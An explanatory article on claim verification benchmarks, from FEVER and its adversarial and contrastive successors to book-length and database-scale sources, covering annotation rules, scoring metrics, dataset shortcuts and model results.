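# Claim verification benchmarks over documents, from FEVER to book-length sources

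## What it means for a document to support a claim

Claim verification is the task of deciding whether a text supports a statement. It belongs to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Fact-checkers want software to do part of their work because false stories spread online faster than journalists can check them. Developers of language models (programs that generate text) need to check their models' summaries and answers against the source documents, since the output can read well and still contain errors. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are sets of claims that people have already labeled with the right verdict. Early benchmarks paired a claim with a single sentence or an encyclopedia entry. Some recent ones pair it with a whole novel, where some methods that work on a paragraph fail.

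A *claim* is a statement that someone can judge against a *source*, which is a document or collection of documents. The *verdict* is the result, and the *verifier* is the person, model or procedure that gives it. Many benchmarks also ask for *evidence*, the sentences or passages of the source that justify the verdict. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) collected 185,445 claims and had people check them against Wikipedia. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (Bekoulis, Papagiannopoulou and Deligiannis, 2020) uses one of these claims as an illustration, "Claire Danes is wedded to an actor from England." The evidence is two sentences from two pages, one naming the actor Hugh Dancy as Danes's husband and the other describing Dancy as English. The verdict is *supported*, and justifying it takes both sentences.

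### Four settings

Benchmarks differ in whether the source comes with the claim or the verifier must search for it, and in whether a person or a model wrote the claim.

In FEVER, people wrote the claims, and a system has to search Wikipedia for evidence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) also uses Wikipedia as the source but takes its claims from biographies written by language models. In summary checking, the source comes with the claim, and a model has usually written the claim. *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this setup with model-written summaries of 26 recent books of fiction. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024), whose dataset is called NoCha, also supplies the book, but people who had read the book wrote most of the claims.

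A verifier that has to search for evidence can look at the wrong page and err even if its judgement is perfect. Who wrote the claims also affects how many are false. Thorne and colleagues could balance their test set so that each verdict covers a third of it. In model output, the share of false claims depends on the model, and most claims are usually correct. In FABLES, readers accepted about 90 per cent of the claims from the best summariser.

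*MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a small model for this kind of checking, treats all these settings as one task, comparing a statement with documents already in hand. That seems right for short documents. But a verifier given a whole novel must still find the relevant passage, so the distinction between given and searched sources is less clear.

### Faithfulness and factuality

*Faithfulness* is a text's agreement with its given source, whether or not the source is right. *Factuality* is its agreement with the world, or in practice with a trusted body of knowledge. A claim can be factual even if the given source doesn't support it.

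Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, give an example of an addition that is true but not faithful to the source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, without giving the year of the election. The journalist's own one-sentence summary and a language model's summary both added "2016", which is correct. Researchers disagree about how often such additions are true. Maynez and colleagues judged over 90 per cent of them wrong in the summaries they examined. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, used a method that deals with entities such as names and found that much of the added content was factual. Under a test of faithfulness, such additions are unsupported whether or not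 they are true.

Min and colleagues found the opposite mismatch when they examined errors by PerplexityAI, a search engine that answers in prose. It wrote that the film *Kick* had brought Sajid Nadiadwala "various" awards for a debut director. The claim matched a sentence in Wikipedia, but that sentence was wrong. A table in Wikipedia listed a single award, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. Min and colleagues counted the claim as not supported, so they relied on the accurate part of an inconsistent source. Their definition assumes that such conflicts do not occur. They are rare in Wikipedia, but Thorne and colleagues found Pakistan's economy ranked 41st in the world on one page and 42nd on another.

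Most benchmarks judge a claim only relative to a source. Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" for this reason, since Wikipedia is only one of the sources a person might consult. Outside knowledge can influence judgments even about fiction, where the events happen only in the book. One reader in FABLES rejected the claim that the book *Wildfire* is the first in its series, remarking that the book does not state this and that it is actually the second. Judged by the book alone, the claim should have received the label "can't verify", which was available to the reader.

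### Entailment, and why support is looser

The idea of support comes from *entailment*, the relation between a passage and a statement that follows from it. An entailment model takes a premise and a hypothesis and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, reprints a typical premise: "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog." This implies that a woman is on the phone, contradicts the statement that she is sleeping, and leaves open whether she is walking her dog. The corresponding verdicts in fact-checking datasets are *supported*, *refuted* and *not enough information*.

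Under linguists' strict definition, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is true. Few everyday inferences pass that test, and the people who built the first entailment datasets relaxed it. Poliak reports that their annotators were to answer yes when a typical reader would infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true. Annotators could draw on common knowledge, such as the fact that a country's president is one of its citizens. In one pair, the text placed a man's office in Century City. He could in theory work somewhere else and never go there, but the guidelines treated this as very unlikely. The aim, according to *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), was to model what a reasonable, attentive and informed person would plausibly infer.

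*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a test. A source supports a claim if an ordinary hearer would agree, at some chosen level of confidence, with the statement "according to the source, [claim]". For example, a source might give George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968), and the claim might be that he was 25 when the album came out. The source doesn't state his age, but a hearer who subtracts the dates will agree. In a harder case, the source gives the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and the claim is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the hearer must also know that these three films make up the trilogy, and not everyone does.

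Whether a document supports a claim depends on how certain the reader must be and how much background knowledge the reader may use. Benchmark designers decide both, so the same claim and document can receive different verdicts in two carefully built benchmarks.

### "Shakira is Canadian"

These decisions change the verdict on a claim that Thorne and colleagues discuss, "Shakira is Canadian". The relevant Wikipedia sentence calls her a Colombian singer. By the "most likely" standard, an annotator could reasonably mark the claim as refuted, since most people whom an encyclopedia calls Colombian are not Canadian. Thorne and colleagues asked for more caution. A person can hold two citizenships, so the verdict should be "not enough information". A sentence reporting that Canada had denied her citizenship would be enough to refute the claim.

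A sentence that gives one value for a property refutes a claim that gives another only if the property can have just one value. Under FEVER's guidelines, a sentence that gives one birthplace refutes a claim that gives another, because a person has only one birthplace. But people can have several jobs, so a sentence that calls someone an actor does not refute the claim that they are a lawyer.

Knowing which properties are exclusive is itself world knowledge, but the same guidelines told annotators to use common sense and leave out their world knowledge. It is not obvious that anyone can apply that rule consistently. Bekoulis and colleagues give another FEVER claim, that the superhero Rogue appears in Canadian comic books, which was labeled refuted because a sentence places Rogue in American comic books. That sentence doesn't rule out a Canadian comic as well, so by the reasoning applied to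 Shakira, the claim should have been treated as neither supported nor refuted.

Whether two sentences contradict each other can also depend on whether they describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman et al., 2015) gives the example of two sentences about a boat sinking, one in the Pacific and the other in the Atlantic. They contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by having both sentences in a pair describe the same photograph. A claim about a novel is not tied to one scene in this way. The novel may contain a dozen quarrels between the same two people, and the verifier has to work out which one the claim is about before it can find a contradiction.

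### Contradiction and silence

Many later benchmarks merge *refuted* and *not enough information* into a single verdict, *not supported*. *MiniCheck* drops the separate class for contradictions because they are rare in its data. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) merges the two verdicts when it reuses FEVER's claims. Merging them is defensible for checking a summary, because a summary should not contain either kind of claim.

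Merging contradicted and unmentioned claims into one "not supported" label discards information that a reader would want. In FActScore, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. PerplexityAI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charities, which his Wikipedia page does not mention. Both claims count as not supported, though the first is an error and the second may well be true. Min and colleagues sorted 30 such claims by hand. A single Wikipedia sentence contradicted 13 of them. They labelled another seven "page-level contradiction", but the examples they print, including the one about Kang, are claims that the page does not mention.

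Automatic metrics can also lose the distinction between contradicted and unsupported claims. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-sentence document, "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited," and the summary "The Knicks beat the Bucks." An entailment model gives the first sentence 0.90 for contradiction and 0.03 for support, and the second sentence 0.90 for neutral and 0.08 for support. The metric keeps only the highest support score, 0.08. This is rightly low, but it comes from the irrelevant sentence about the fans, and the metric discards the first sentence's high contradiction score. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, observed that the metrics of the time did not separate the two kinds of error. Their own example shows that the distinction can be hard for people too.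 A summary reports that an earthquake killed at least seven people, while the article mentions "no immediate reports of injuries or damage". Huang and colleagues class the deaths as neither supported nor contradicted by the source, but one could argue that the article contradicts them.

The difference between "refuted" and "not enough information" matters more as documents get longer. A verifier can justify "refuted" by pointing to a passage, but to justify "not enough information" it has to show that no relevant passage exists, which is easy for a paragraph and laborious for a book. The readers in FABLES could not cite evidence for or against 107 of their 3,158 claims, even though they had read the books and had the text in front of them.

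A three-way scheme does not always include a label for documents that don't address the claim. Truong and Tian (2026) write in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that FEVER's three verdicts have become standard, but the dataset they use reduces 23 different ratings by professional fact-checkers to true, false and *mixture*.

### How benchmarks keep score

Suppose a verifier checks 100 claims, of which the source supports 90. It rejects six of the other ten and, by mistake, two of the supported claims. It therefore approves 88 supported claims and four unsupported ones.

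| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (88 + 6) / 100 | 94% |
| Precision (unsupported) | share of rejected claims that deserved rejection | 6 / 8 | 75% |
| Recall (unsupported) | share of unsupported claims that the verifier caught | 6 / 10 | 60% |
| F1 (unsupported) | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) | 0.67 |
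| Macro F1 | mean of the F1 scores for the two verdicts | (0.67 + 0.97) / 2 | 0.82 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims | (88/90 + 6/10) / 2 | 79% |
| False approval rate | share of unsupported claims that the verifier passed | 4 / 10 | 40% |

Accuracy overstates a verifier's ability when most claims are supported. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a verifier that approves all of them without reading them scores 90 per cent on accuracy, but its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent and its false approval rate is 100 per cent. Kim and colleagues had nearly the same proportions when they tested automatic verifiers on 654 faithful and 69 unfaithful claims, and they reported a separate F1 score for each label. Merging verdicts can create a similar imbalance. Bowman and colleagues point out that when their three equal classes are merged into two, always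 answering "not entailed" is right 66 per cent of the time.

Precision and recall also apply to evidence. If annotators marked four sentences as evidence and a system returns five, including two of those four, its precision is 40 per cent and its recall is 50 per cent.

Measures of agreement between annotators need to correct for chance. Suppose two people each mark 90 of 100 claims as supported and give the same verdict on 90 claims. If they marked claims at random in those proportions, they would still agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). The statistic *kappa* divides their agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and Krippendorff's alpha, which Karpinska and colleagues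 use, serves the same purpose. FEVER's annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 on the three verdicts. Bowman and colleagues report 0.70 overall, but only 0.60 for the neutral label against 0.77 for contradiction, so annotators agreed least about when a text leaves a matter open.

### Tokens and context windows

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens in a text depends on how the model splits it. The average book in NoCha has 98,587 words and 127,324 tokens, or about 1.3 tokens per word. The average premise in the photograph-based dataset of Bowman and colleagues has only 14 tokens.

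A model's *context window* is the number of tokens it can take in at once. In the 2024 tests by Karpinska and colleagues, GPT-4o had a window of 128,000 tokens, Claude 3 Opus 200,000 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a million. The longest book had 336,288 tokens, and GPT-4o could attempt only 617 of the 1,001 pairs of claims because the books for the rest did not fit. The limits of small models inside a larger system are easier to overlook. Truong and Tian filter articles with a model that reads only the first 256 tokens, so their system judges the relevance of a long article mostly by its opening. The longest article they describe exceeds 148,000 words.

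### From FEVER to NoCha

FEVER (2018) made searching for evidence part of the task. QAFactEval (2021) is a metric that checks summaries, mostly of news articles, by generating questions from the summary and looking for the answers in the article. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore for longer model-written texts. It splits a biography into short statements and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. Two datasets from overlapping groups of researchers extended this work to whole books in 2024. FABLES records readers' verdicts on claims from book summaries. NoCha pairs each true claim about a book with a false one on the same point, and gives a model credit only if it judges both correctly.

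## FEVER and the fact-checking datasets that followed it

Until 2018, researchers who wanted to train software to check claims had few suitable examples. The Fake News Challenge, a 2017 competition, used 300 claims. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, offered 12,800, but its journalists explain their ratings in prose that doesn't mark the evidence in a form software can use. To get more examples, Thorne and colleagues had people write claims from Wikipedia. This made FEVER large, but it also left patterns in the claims' wording that researchers tried to remove in several later datasets.

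### How people made the claims

Thorne and colleagues took a copy of the English Wikipedia from June 2017 and drew sentences at random from the introductions of about 50,000 popular pages. An annotator received one sentence and wrote claims about the subject of its page, each containing a single piece of information. Annotators also received a *dictionary*, which listed the linked terms in the sentence with the opening sentence of each term's own page. This let them write claims that were harder to check than a rewording of the sentence, without relying on their own knowledge, which Wikipedia might not support. For example, one source sentence lists India's six neighbours, and the dictionary entry for China gives its population as the largest in the world. An annotator combined the two into the claim that India shares a land border with the world's most populous country.

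The annotators then altered their claims in six ways, which Thorne and colleagues call *mutations*. The guidelines illustrate them with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK."

| Mutation | Example | Relation to the original claim |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom | same meaning |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before | contradicts it |
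| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France | the original leaves this open |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner | the original leaves this open |
| Make more specific | Obama made a state visit to London | implies the original |
| Make more general | Obama visited a country in the EU | follows from the original |

The type of mutation doesn't determine the verdict. A sentence about Obama touring the UK doesn't show whether he visited France, but another Wikipedia page may well report such a visit. Annotators therefore labeled every claim in a separate stage. They knew which page a claim came from but did not see the original sentence. They saw the introduction of that page and of the pages it linked to, and they could add the introduction of any other page. The recommended limit was two or three minutes per claim. If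 they chose *supported* or *refuted*, they also marked the sentences that justified the verdict.

The annotators wrote some rules for recurring cases. Evidence that someone has won five Academy Awards supports the claim that they have won three. An actor is not the character, so nothing can support the claim that Tom Cruise took part in a heist in a *Mission: Impossible* film. If a claim says a person appeared in a film that the person's page doesn't mention, the annotator could refute it only by showing that the person was born after the film's release or first acted some years after it. These rules go beyond what most readers would think of as "support", and a system trained on FEVER has to learn them from the labels.

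The finished dataset contains 185,445 claims with a mean length of 9.4 tokens. For 16.8 per cent of them the evidence combines several sentences, and for 12.2 per cent it comes from more than one page. The annotators set aside another 6.6 per cent of the claims they wrote, such as "Sons of Anarchy premiered," because these were too vague to check.

Thorne and colleagues tested the labels in three ways. First, five annotators labeled each of 7,506 claims, which gave a kappa of 0.68. Second, for 1 per cent of the data, expert annotators with no time limit searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. Judged against the experts' lists, 95.4 per cent of the sentences that ordinary annotators had marked were valid, but the ordinary annotators had found only 72.4 per cent of the valid sentences. Some of these omissions are harmless. For the claim that Akshay Kumar is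 an actor, an expert added 34 sentences, most of them film credits. Third, Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves and judged 91.2 per cent correct. Only four had the wrong verdict. The most common fault was a correct verdict with evidence that didn't fully justify it.

*CFEVER* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) repeated the procedure to build a Chinese dataset of 30,012 claims, with a kappa of 0.793. In a review of 700 of the claims, 84.4 per cent had both a correct label and correct evidence. People seem to agree on a verdict more easily than they can list the evidence for it.

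### The FEVER score

The FEVER score is the share of claims for which a system earns credit. For a supported or refuted claim, the system must give the right verdict and return at least one complete *evidence set*, a minimal group of sentences that together justify the verdict. A claim can have several such sets. For a claim labeled "not enough information", only the verdict has to be right.

Thorne and colleagues give the example of a claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the United States. The annotated evidence is two sentences, one placing the riots in Los Angeles County and the other, from the page about that county, calling it the country's most populous. Suppose four systems return the following answers.

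| Verdict | Evidence returned | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | both sentences and three irrelevant ones | 1 |
| Supported | only the sentence about the riots | 0 |
| Refuted | both sentences | 0 |
| Supported | the sentence about the riots, and a sentence from the page on California that gives the same fact about the county | 0 |

A human reader would accept the last answer, but it gets no credit because no annotator recorded the sentence from the California page. Thorne and colleagues knew this would happen, since annotators had missed more than a quarter of the evidence. They examined 961 wrong answers from their own system, and in 210 of them it had retrieved valid evidence that nobody had annotated.

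After the first FEVER competition, volunteers reviewed 618 claims on which at least one entry had failed and found 308 new evidence sets, according to *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). They also found 87 claims labelled "not enough information" that Wikipedia supports or refutes. The organisers had favoured claims that many systems got wrong, so the error rate in the whole test set is probably lower than these numbers suggest. Still, a "not enough information" label in FEVER can mean only that the annotator missed the evidence. The sources were short introductions to Wikipedia articles, and an annotator who had to list every relevant passage in a novel would presumably miss more.

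The FEVER score does not measure precision, so irrelevant sentences don't lower it, but it considers only five sentences per claim. Bekoulis and colleagues point out that without this limit, a system could return everything it found, and its FEVER score would equal its verdict accuracy. Even with the limit, returning more evidence helps. In the 2018 competition, the team Papelo scored 57.4 with an evidence precision of 92 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, while a team from University College London scored 62.5 with a precision of 22 per cent and a recall of 83 per cent.

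### Scores from 2018 to 2023

The first baseline picked the five pages closest to the claim, then the five closest sentences on those pages, and gave these to an entailment model. Both searches used TF-IDF, a method that ranks texts by the words they share with the claim and gives rare words more weight. Thorne and colleagues report that the system chose the right verdict for 50.9 per cent of the test claims. When its evidence was also scored, it got 31.9 per cent, below the 33.3 per cent that a program would have scored by always answering "not enough information".

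Most of the losses came from the searches. On the development set, the five retrieved pages contained complete evidence for 55.3 per cent of the claims that needed it, and the five selected sentences did so for 44.2 per cent. When the entailment model received the annotators' evidence sentences instead, it was right 80.8 per cent of the time. That fell to 63.7 per cent when it received the full documents containing those sentences, so even a modest amount of surrounding text lowered its accuracy by 17 percentage points.

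Claims without evidence caused a different problem, because the entailment model needed examples of them paired with uninformative sentences to learn the verdict "not enough information", and annotators had marked no sentences for these claims. Thorne and colleagues tried pairing them with random Wikipedia sentences and with sentences from the most closely related page. The model trained on random sentences did better when given the annotators' evidence, at 88.0 per cent against 80.8, but much worse in the complete system, scoring 23.5 against 32.6. Searches return sentences that are on topic but don't settle the claim, and the model trained on random sentences often misclassified them as support or refutation.

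Twenty-three teams entered the 2018 competition, and 19 beat the baseline, which scored 27.5 per cent on the test set. Eight teams scored less than the 33.3 per cent that a system would get by always answering "not enough information". The winning team, from the University of North Carolina, scored 64.2 per cent. Its system looked for page titles that matched keywords in the claim, and used each page's view count to help rank them.

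Scores rose further once teams adopted language models pretrained on large amounts of text. *BEVERS* (DeHaven and Scott, 2023) reached 77.7 per cent, with the right verdict on 80.2 per cent of claims. The gap between the two measures had fallen from 19 points for the first baseline to under three, so a system that got the verdict right nearly always had acceptable evidence too. DeHaven and Scott credit careful tuning more than any new idea. Following the hyperlinks in the sentences already found raised evidence recall on the development set from 92.0 to 94.4 per cent.

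One version of the system judges each evidence sentence separately, so it cannot combine facts from two sentences. It still scored 76.1 per cent, against 76.7 for a version that reads all five sentences together. High scores on FEVER are therefore weak evidence that a system can combine facts from different places, as a reader of a long text often must.

### Verdicts without evidence

In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on FEVER that was given only the claim. It used BERT, a language model pretrained on text that includes Wikipedia, and was right 61.7 per cent of the time, only 8 points behind the system that had won the 2018 competition. Without evidence, a classifier should be right about a third of the time on a balanced test with three verdicts.

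Much of this comes from wording. In the training data, refuted claims contain 83 per cent of the occurrences of "did not", 90 per cent of "yet to" and 88 per cent of "failed to". These phrases arose because annotators who had to mutate a true claim into a false one often negated it. Thorne and colleagues had noticed during trials that people tended to just add "not", and had changed the annotation screen to discourage this. Some annotators may have switched to "refused to" and "unable to", which predict the verdict just as well.

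A claim-only classifier can also use world knowledge, since many false claims are implausible. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older type of model twice, once starting with word representations learned from a large body of text and once with random ones, which carry no knowledge. The first version reached 57.3 per cent and the second 54.1 per cent. World knowledge therefore helps a little, but most of the advantage over chance remains without it.

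*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports a similar figure for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, which reached 61.5 per cent from the claim alone and 88.9 per cent with the evidence. On a test with only supported and refuted claims, where guessing would give 50 per cent, the model reached 79.1 per cent without evidence and 92.2 per cent with it. The evidence therefore helped the model on FEVER, but on two other fact-checking collections, MultiFC and Liar-Plus, it did better without the accompanying text.

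Schuster and colleagues built a *symmetric* test set to measure how much systems depended on the shortcut. They started with a claim and its evidence, such as the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and a sentence describing him as one. They then wrote an opposing pair, in which both the claim and the invented evidence describe him as American. Each piece of evidence supports the claim in its own pair and refutes the claim in the other. Every claim therefore appears once with each verdict, so its wording alone can't be used to predict the verdict.

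The test has 956 combinations of claim and evidence, and two people who labeled a sample of them agreed with the intended verdict 94 per cent of the time. The 2018 winner's accuracy fell from 81.8 per cent on ordinary supported and refuted claims to 58.7 per cent on this test, and BERT's fell from 86.2 to 58.3 per cent. Schuster and colleagues also retrained BERT with extra weight on claims whose verdict differs from the one their give-away phrase usually signals, but this raised its accuracy to only 61.6 per cent. Since half of the evidence is fictional, the test also penalises a system that answers from memory. That seems fair if the aim is faithfulness to the given source, but the drop in accuracy therefore has more than one cause.

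### Adversarial claims

The organisers of FEVER invited people to attack the systems directly. In the competition that Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, describe, "builders" submitted systems, "breakers" wrote up to 1,000 new claims each to make those systems fail, and "fixers" used half of the new claims to repair them. The organisers checked the new claims, because a breaker could otherwise win by mislabeling them. They then scored each system on *resilience*, a weighted average of its FEVER scores on the different breakers' claims:

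resilience = Σ (share of the breaker's claims that are valid × FEVER score on them) / Σ (share of the breaker's claims that are valid)

The system with the best FEVER score on the original test, 68.5 per cent, had a resilience of 35.8. Papelo scored 57.4 on the original test but had the highest resilience, 37.3. Only one team entered a repaired system, which gained 3.7 points of resilience, partly from handwritten rules for dates, and 1.7 points on the original test.

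In one simple attack, a team replaced "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005", and the eight systems averaged 27.5 per cent on date changes of this kind. The average fell to 8.3 per cent on claims that combined dates with facts from several pages, though there were only 24 of these. Another team rewrote Wikipedia sentences in vocabulary borrowed from other texts. The systems gave the right verdict on 43 per cent of these claims but never found the right evidence, so every system scored zero. Nine claims are too few for a reliable measurement, but the result is consistent with searches that depend on shared words.

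### Changing the evidence

In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) kept the claim fixed and changed the source. Their dataset, VitaminC, uses Wikipedia's edit history. For example, one edit updated worldwide sales of the Toyota Prius from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. The old sentence supports the claim that Toyota sold fewer than 5 million, and the new one refutes it. Annotators examined 304,671 edited sentences and found that 107,056 of the edits changed a fact. Where possible, they wrote two opposing claims for each edit. The dataset has 488,904 claim-sentence pairs, including some made by rewriting FEVER evidence.

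A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56 per cent of the cases where the evidence had changed. After training on both datasets, it did so in 86 per cent. Accuracy on FEVER hardly changed, falling by 0.4 points for the larger of the two models tested. NoCha, the benchmark on novels, uses a similar contrast but changes the claim instead of the source.

Current models are better at this, but not reliably. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, used 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the two versions of the evidence differ only in a number. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged both versions correctly in 84.3 per cent of the pairs without special training. Training on VitaminC raised this to 96.6 per cent.

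They also trained the model on a different dataset, in which they had altered the numbers in the claims but left the evidence unchanged. Its result on VitaminC fell to 54.5 per cent. The model had learned to check whether two numbers were close, so it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim of more than $25 million. Training on both datasets together brought the result to 97.2 per cent, so a model can learn both skills, although learning one does not teach it the other.

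The same experiments show how much a score can depend on the labels available. Aarnes and Setty altered numbers in true claims and labeled the results false. GPT-5.4 Pro, a much larger model from OpenAI, identified 74.0 per cent of these altered claims as false. It identified 90.1 per cent when they had put in a random number, but only 17.0 per cent when they had replaced the digits with "#" symbols. A claim with a missing number is arguably not false, and "not enough information" would suit it better, but the dataset allowed only "true" and "false".

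### More pages, tables, science and the web

Jiang and colleagues (2020) found that 87 per cent of FEVER claims need only one Wikipedia page. They built HoVer, which has about 26,000 claims, to test claims that need several. Lin and colleagues describe its construction as an extension of FEVER's. Their own dataset shares FEVER's limitation, since 87 to 89 per cent of its claims have evidence from a single page. People who write claims from one sentence apparently don't produce many that span pages, even when shown linked pages, so anyone designing a benchmark for combining evidence has to ask for such claims specifically.

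FEVEROUS (Aly and colleagues, 2021) extends the task to the tables in Wikipedia. FEVER accepts only sentences as evidence, so a verifier could not cite the table that contradicted the text about the film *Kick*. Tables also require different operations. To check that one country won more medals than another, a verifier has to find two cells and compare them, and the page may not state the result in any sentence.

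In SciFact, the claims come from experts and the sources are scientific papers. DeHaven and Scott give its size as 1,409 claims and 5,183 abstracts, less than a hundredth of FEVER's number of claims. They ran their FEVER system on it almost unchanged. It achieved the best F1 for labeling abstracts, 73.2 against 72.5 for the previous leader. When the score also required the right sentences, it reached only 58.1 against 67.2. DeHaven and Scott blame the search component, which matches words. The claims are often in lay terms and the abstracts in technical ones, so a search for the claim's own words misses relevant sentences. Wikipedia had mostly hidden this weakness, because a claim about a person or a film usually contains the title of the page that settles it. (Researchers have since found errors in the labels of both HoVer and SciFact.)

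AVeriTeC replaces invented claims with ones that people have made in public life, and takes its evidence from the web. This removes the mutations that revealed FEVER's verdicts, but the verifier no longer has a fixed collection to search.

Aarnes and Setty tested Qwen3-8B on 119 numerical claims from the 2025 version of AVeriTeC and 631 altered versions of them. They supplied the evidence, so their results don't measure the model's ability to find it. The model was right on 95.3 per cent of the cases where it gave a usable verdict, but it gave none in 37.5 per cent of cases. If those cases counted as errors, its accuracy would be about 60 per cent. After training on altered numerical claims from another dataset, the model gave a verdict every time and was right on 93.2 per cent. On the cases that both versions answered, the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Many papers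 exclude unusable answers when they calculate accuracy, and here that choice changes which version looks better.

### ClaimDB: evidence too large to read

In all of these datasets, the evidence for a claim is short enough to read once a verifier has found it. In *ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026), the evidence is too long to read. Each of the benchmark's 53,368 claims concerns one of 80 real databases on subjects such as schools, crime and sport. The average claim comes with 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or about 110 million tokens if written out as text. The long-context models that the paper cites for comparison accept one or two million tokens.

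They started from an existing collection of questions about these databases, each paired with a query in SQL, the standard database language. They kept only questions whose query sorts records, computes something such as an average, or joins at least three tables, which excluded questions that a single record can answer. They then ran the queries and had GPT-5 write claims from the results. For a question about which Californian cities have the lowest school enrolment, GPT-5 wrote one claim that lists the right five cities and a contradictory one that names other places.

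For "not enough information", GPT-5 wrote three kinds of claim. Some concern matters the database doesn't record, for example that most families in one of the towns prefer homeschooling. Some are about what would have happened if a town had opened a new school, and others are opinions, such as which town has the most nurturing schools. Three models from other companies then reviewed all the claims, and any claim that drew an objection was removed, about 14 per cent in total. In a sample of 150 claims that people had also checked, the models caught all four bad ones, which is encouraging, but the test was very small.

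The test set has about 1,000 claims, a third for each verdict. For two of the three kinds of unanswerable claim, Theologitis and colleagues used only those closest in meaning to the contents of the database, since claims on remote topics would be too easy to recognise as unanswerable. A language model checked each claim and could write up to 20 SQL queries and read the results. The best of the 30 models, GPT-5-mini, was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and 17 models scored below 55 per cent. The models tested were small or inexpensive ones from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

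The better models seem to have gone wrong mostly by querying the database for the wrong information. Writing valid SQL was not their main difficulty, since 93 per cent of GPT-5-mini's queries ran without error, as did 99 per cent of those from Claude Haiku 4.5, which came second. The failed queries were spread evenly over right and wrong verdicts.

Theologitis and colleagues also ran GPT-5-mini without access to the databases. Its accuracy fell to 36.7 per cent, close to chance, so it had not simply memorised the answers. This is a weaker check than the one Schuster and colleagues made on FEVER, because nobody had trained the model to exploit the claims' wording. A classifier trained on ClaimDB might learn to label a claim unanswerable when it begins with "If" or is about what is "most nurturing".

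GPT-5-mini almost never answered "not enough information" when the database settled the claim, but it gave a definite verdict on 22 per cent of the claims that the database could not settle. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 32 per cent of them. Many of the small open models had the opposite problem and answered "not enough information" far too often. The smallest version of Qwen3 correctly labelled 98 per cent of the unanswerable claims, but only because it gave the same answer to nearly every claim, and its overall accuracy was 36.6 per cent.

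How serious this is depends on the use. Many benchmarks for summaries merge the two negative verdicts into "not supported". If the same is done here, the published precision and recall imply that GPT-5-mini approved about 36 of 667 unsupported claims, or roughly 5 per cent, and rejected about a quarter of the supported ones. For someone checking a summary, the false alarms would be the greater nuisance. For an analyst who wants to know whether the data can answer a question, it is worse to get a confident "refuted" on an unanswerable claim, an error the merged score would hide.

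Many claims in ClaimDB, like many claims about a whole book, can't be checked against any single passage. The average of a million records doesn't appear in any one of them, just as a character's gradual change of heart may not appear in any one scene. But a program can compute the average exactly. A database also has a schema, a list of its tables and columns with no equivalent in a novel, from which a verifier can learn that the database contains nothing about homeschooling without opening any records.

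## Checking a summary against its source with entailment and questions

Unlike a FEVER system, a verifier that checks a summary already has the source, which is the article that was summarised. The claims it checks are the summary's own sentences. Some may copy the article, others may merge two events, and few state only one fact. The benchmarks in this section label each summary as a whole, so a single error makes the summary inconsistent with its source.

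Nearly all of this research used news articles. In the CNN/DailyMail collection, three bullet points by an editor serve as each article's summary. In XSum, the first sentence of an article serves as the summary and the rest as the source. That first sentence often contains details, such as first names, that the rest leaves out, so many of the summaries used to train a summariser on XSum contain information missing from their source.

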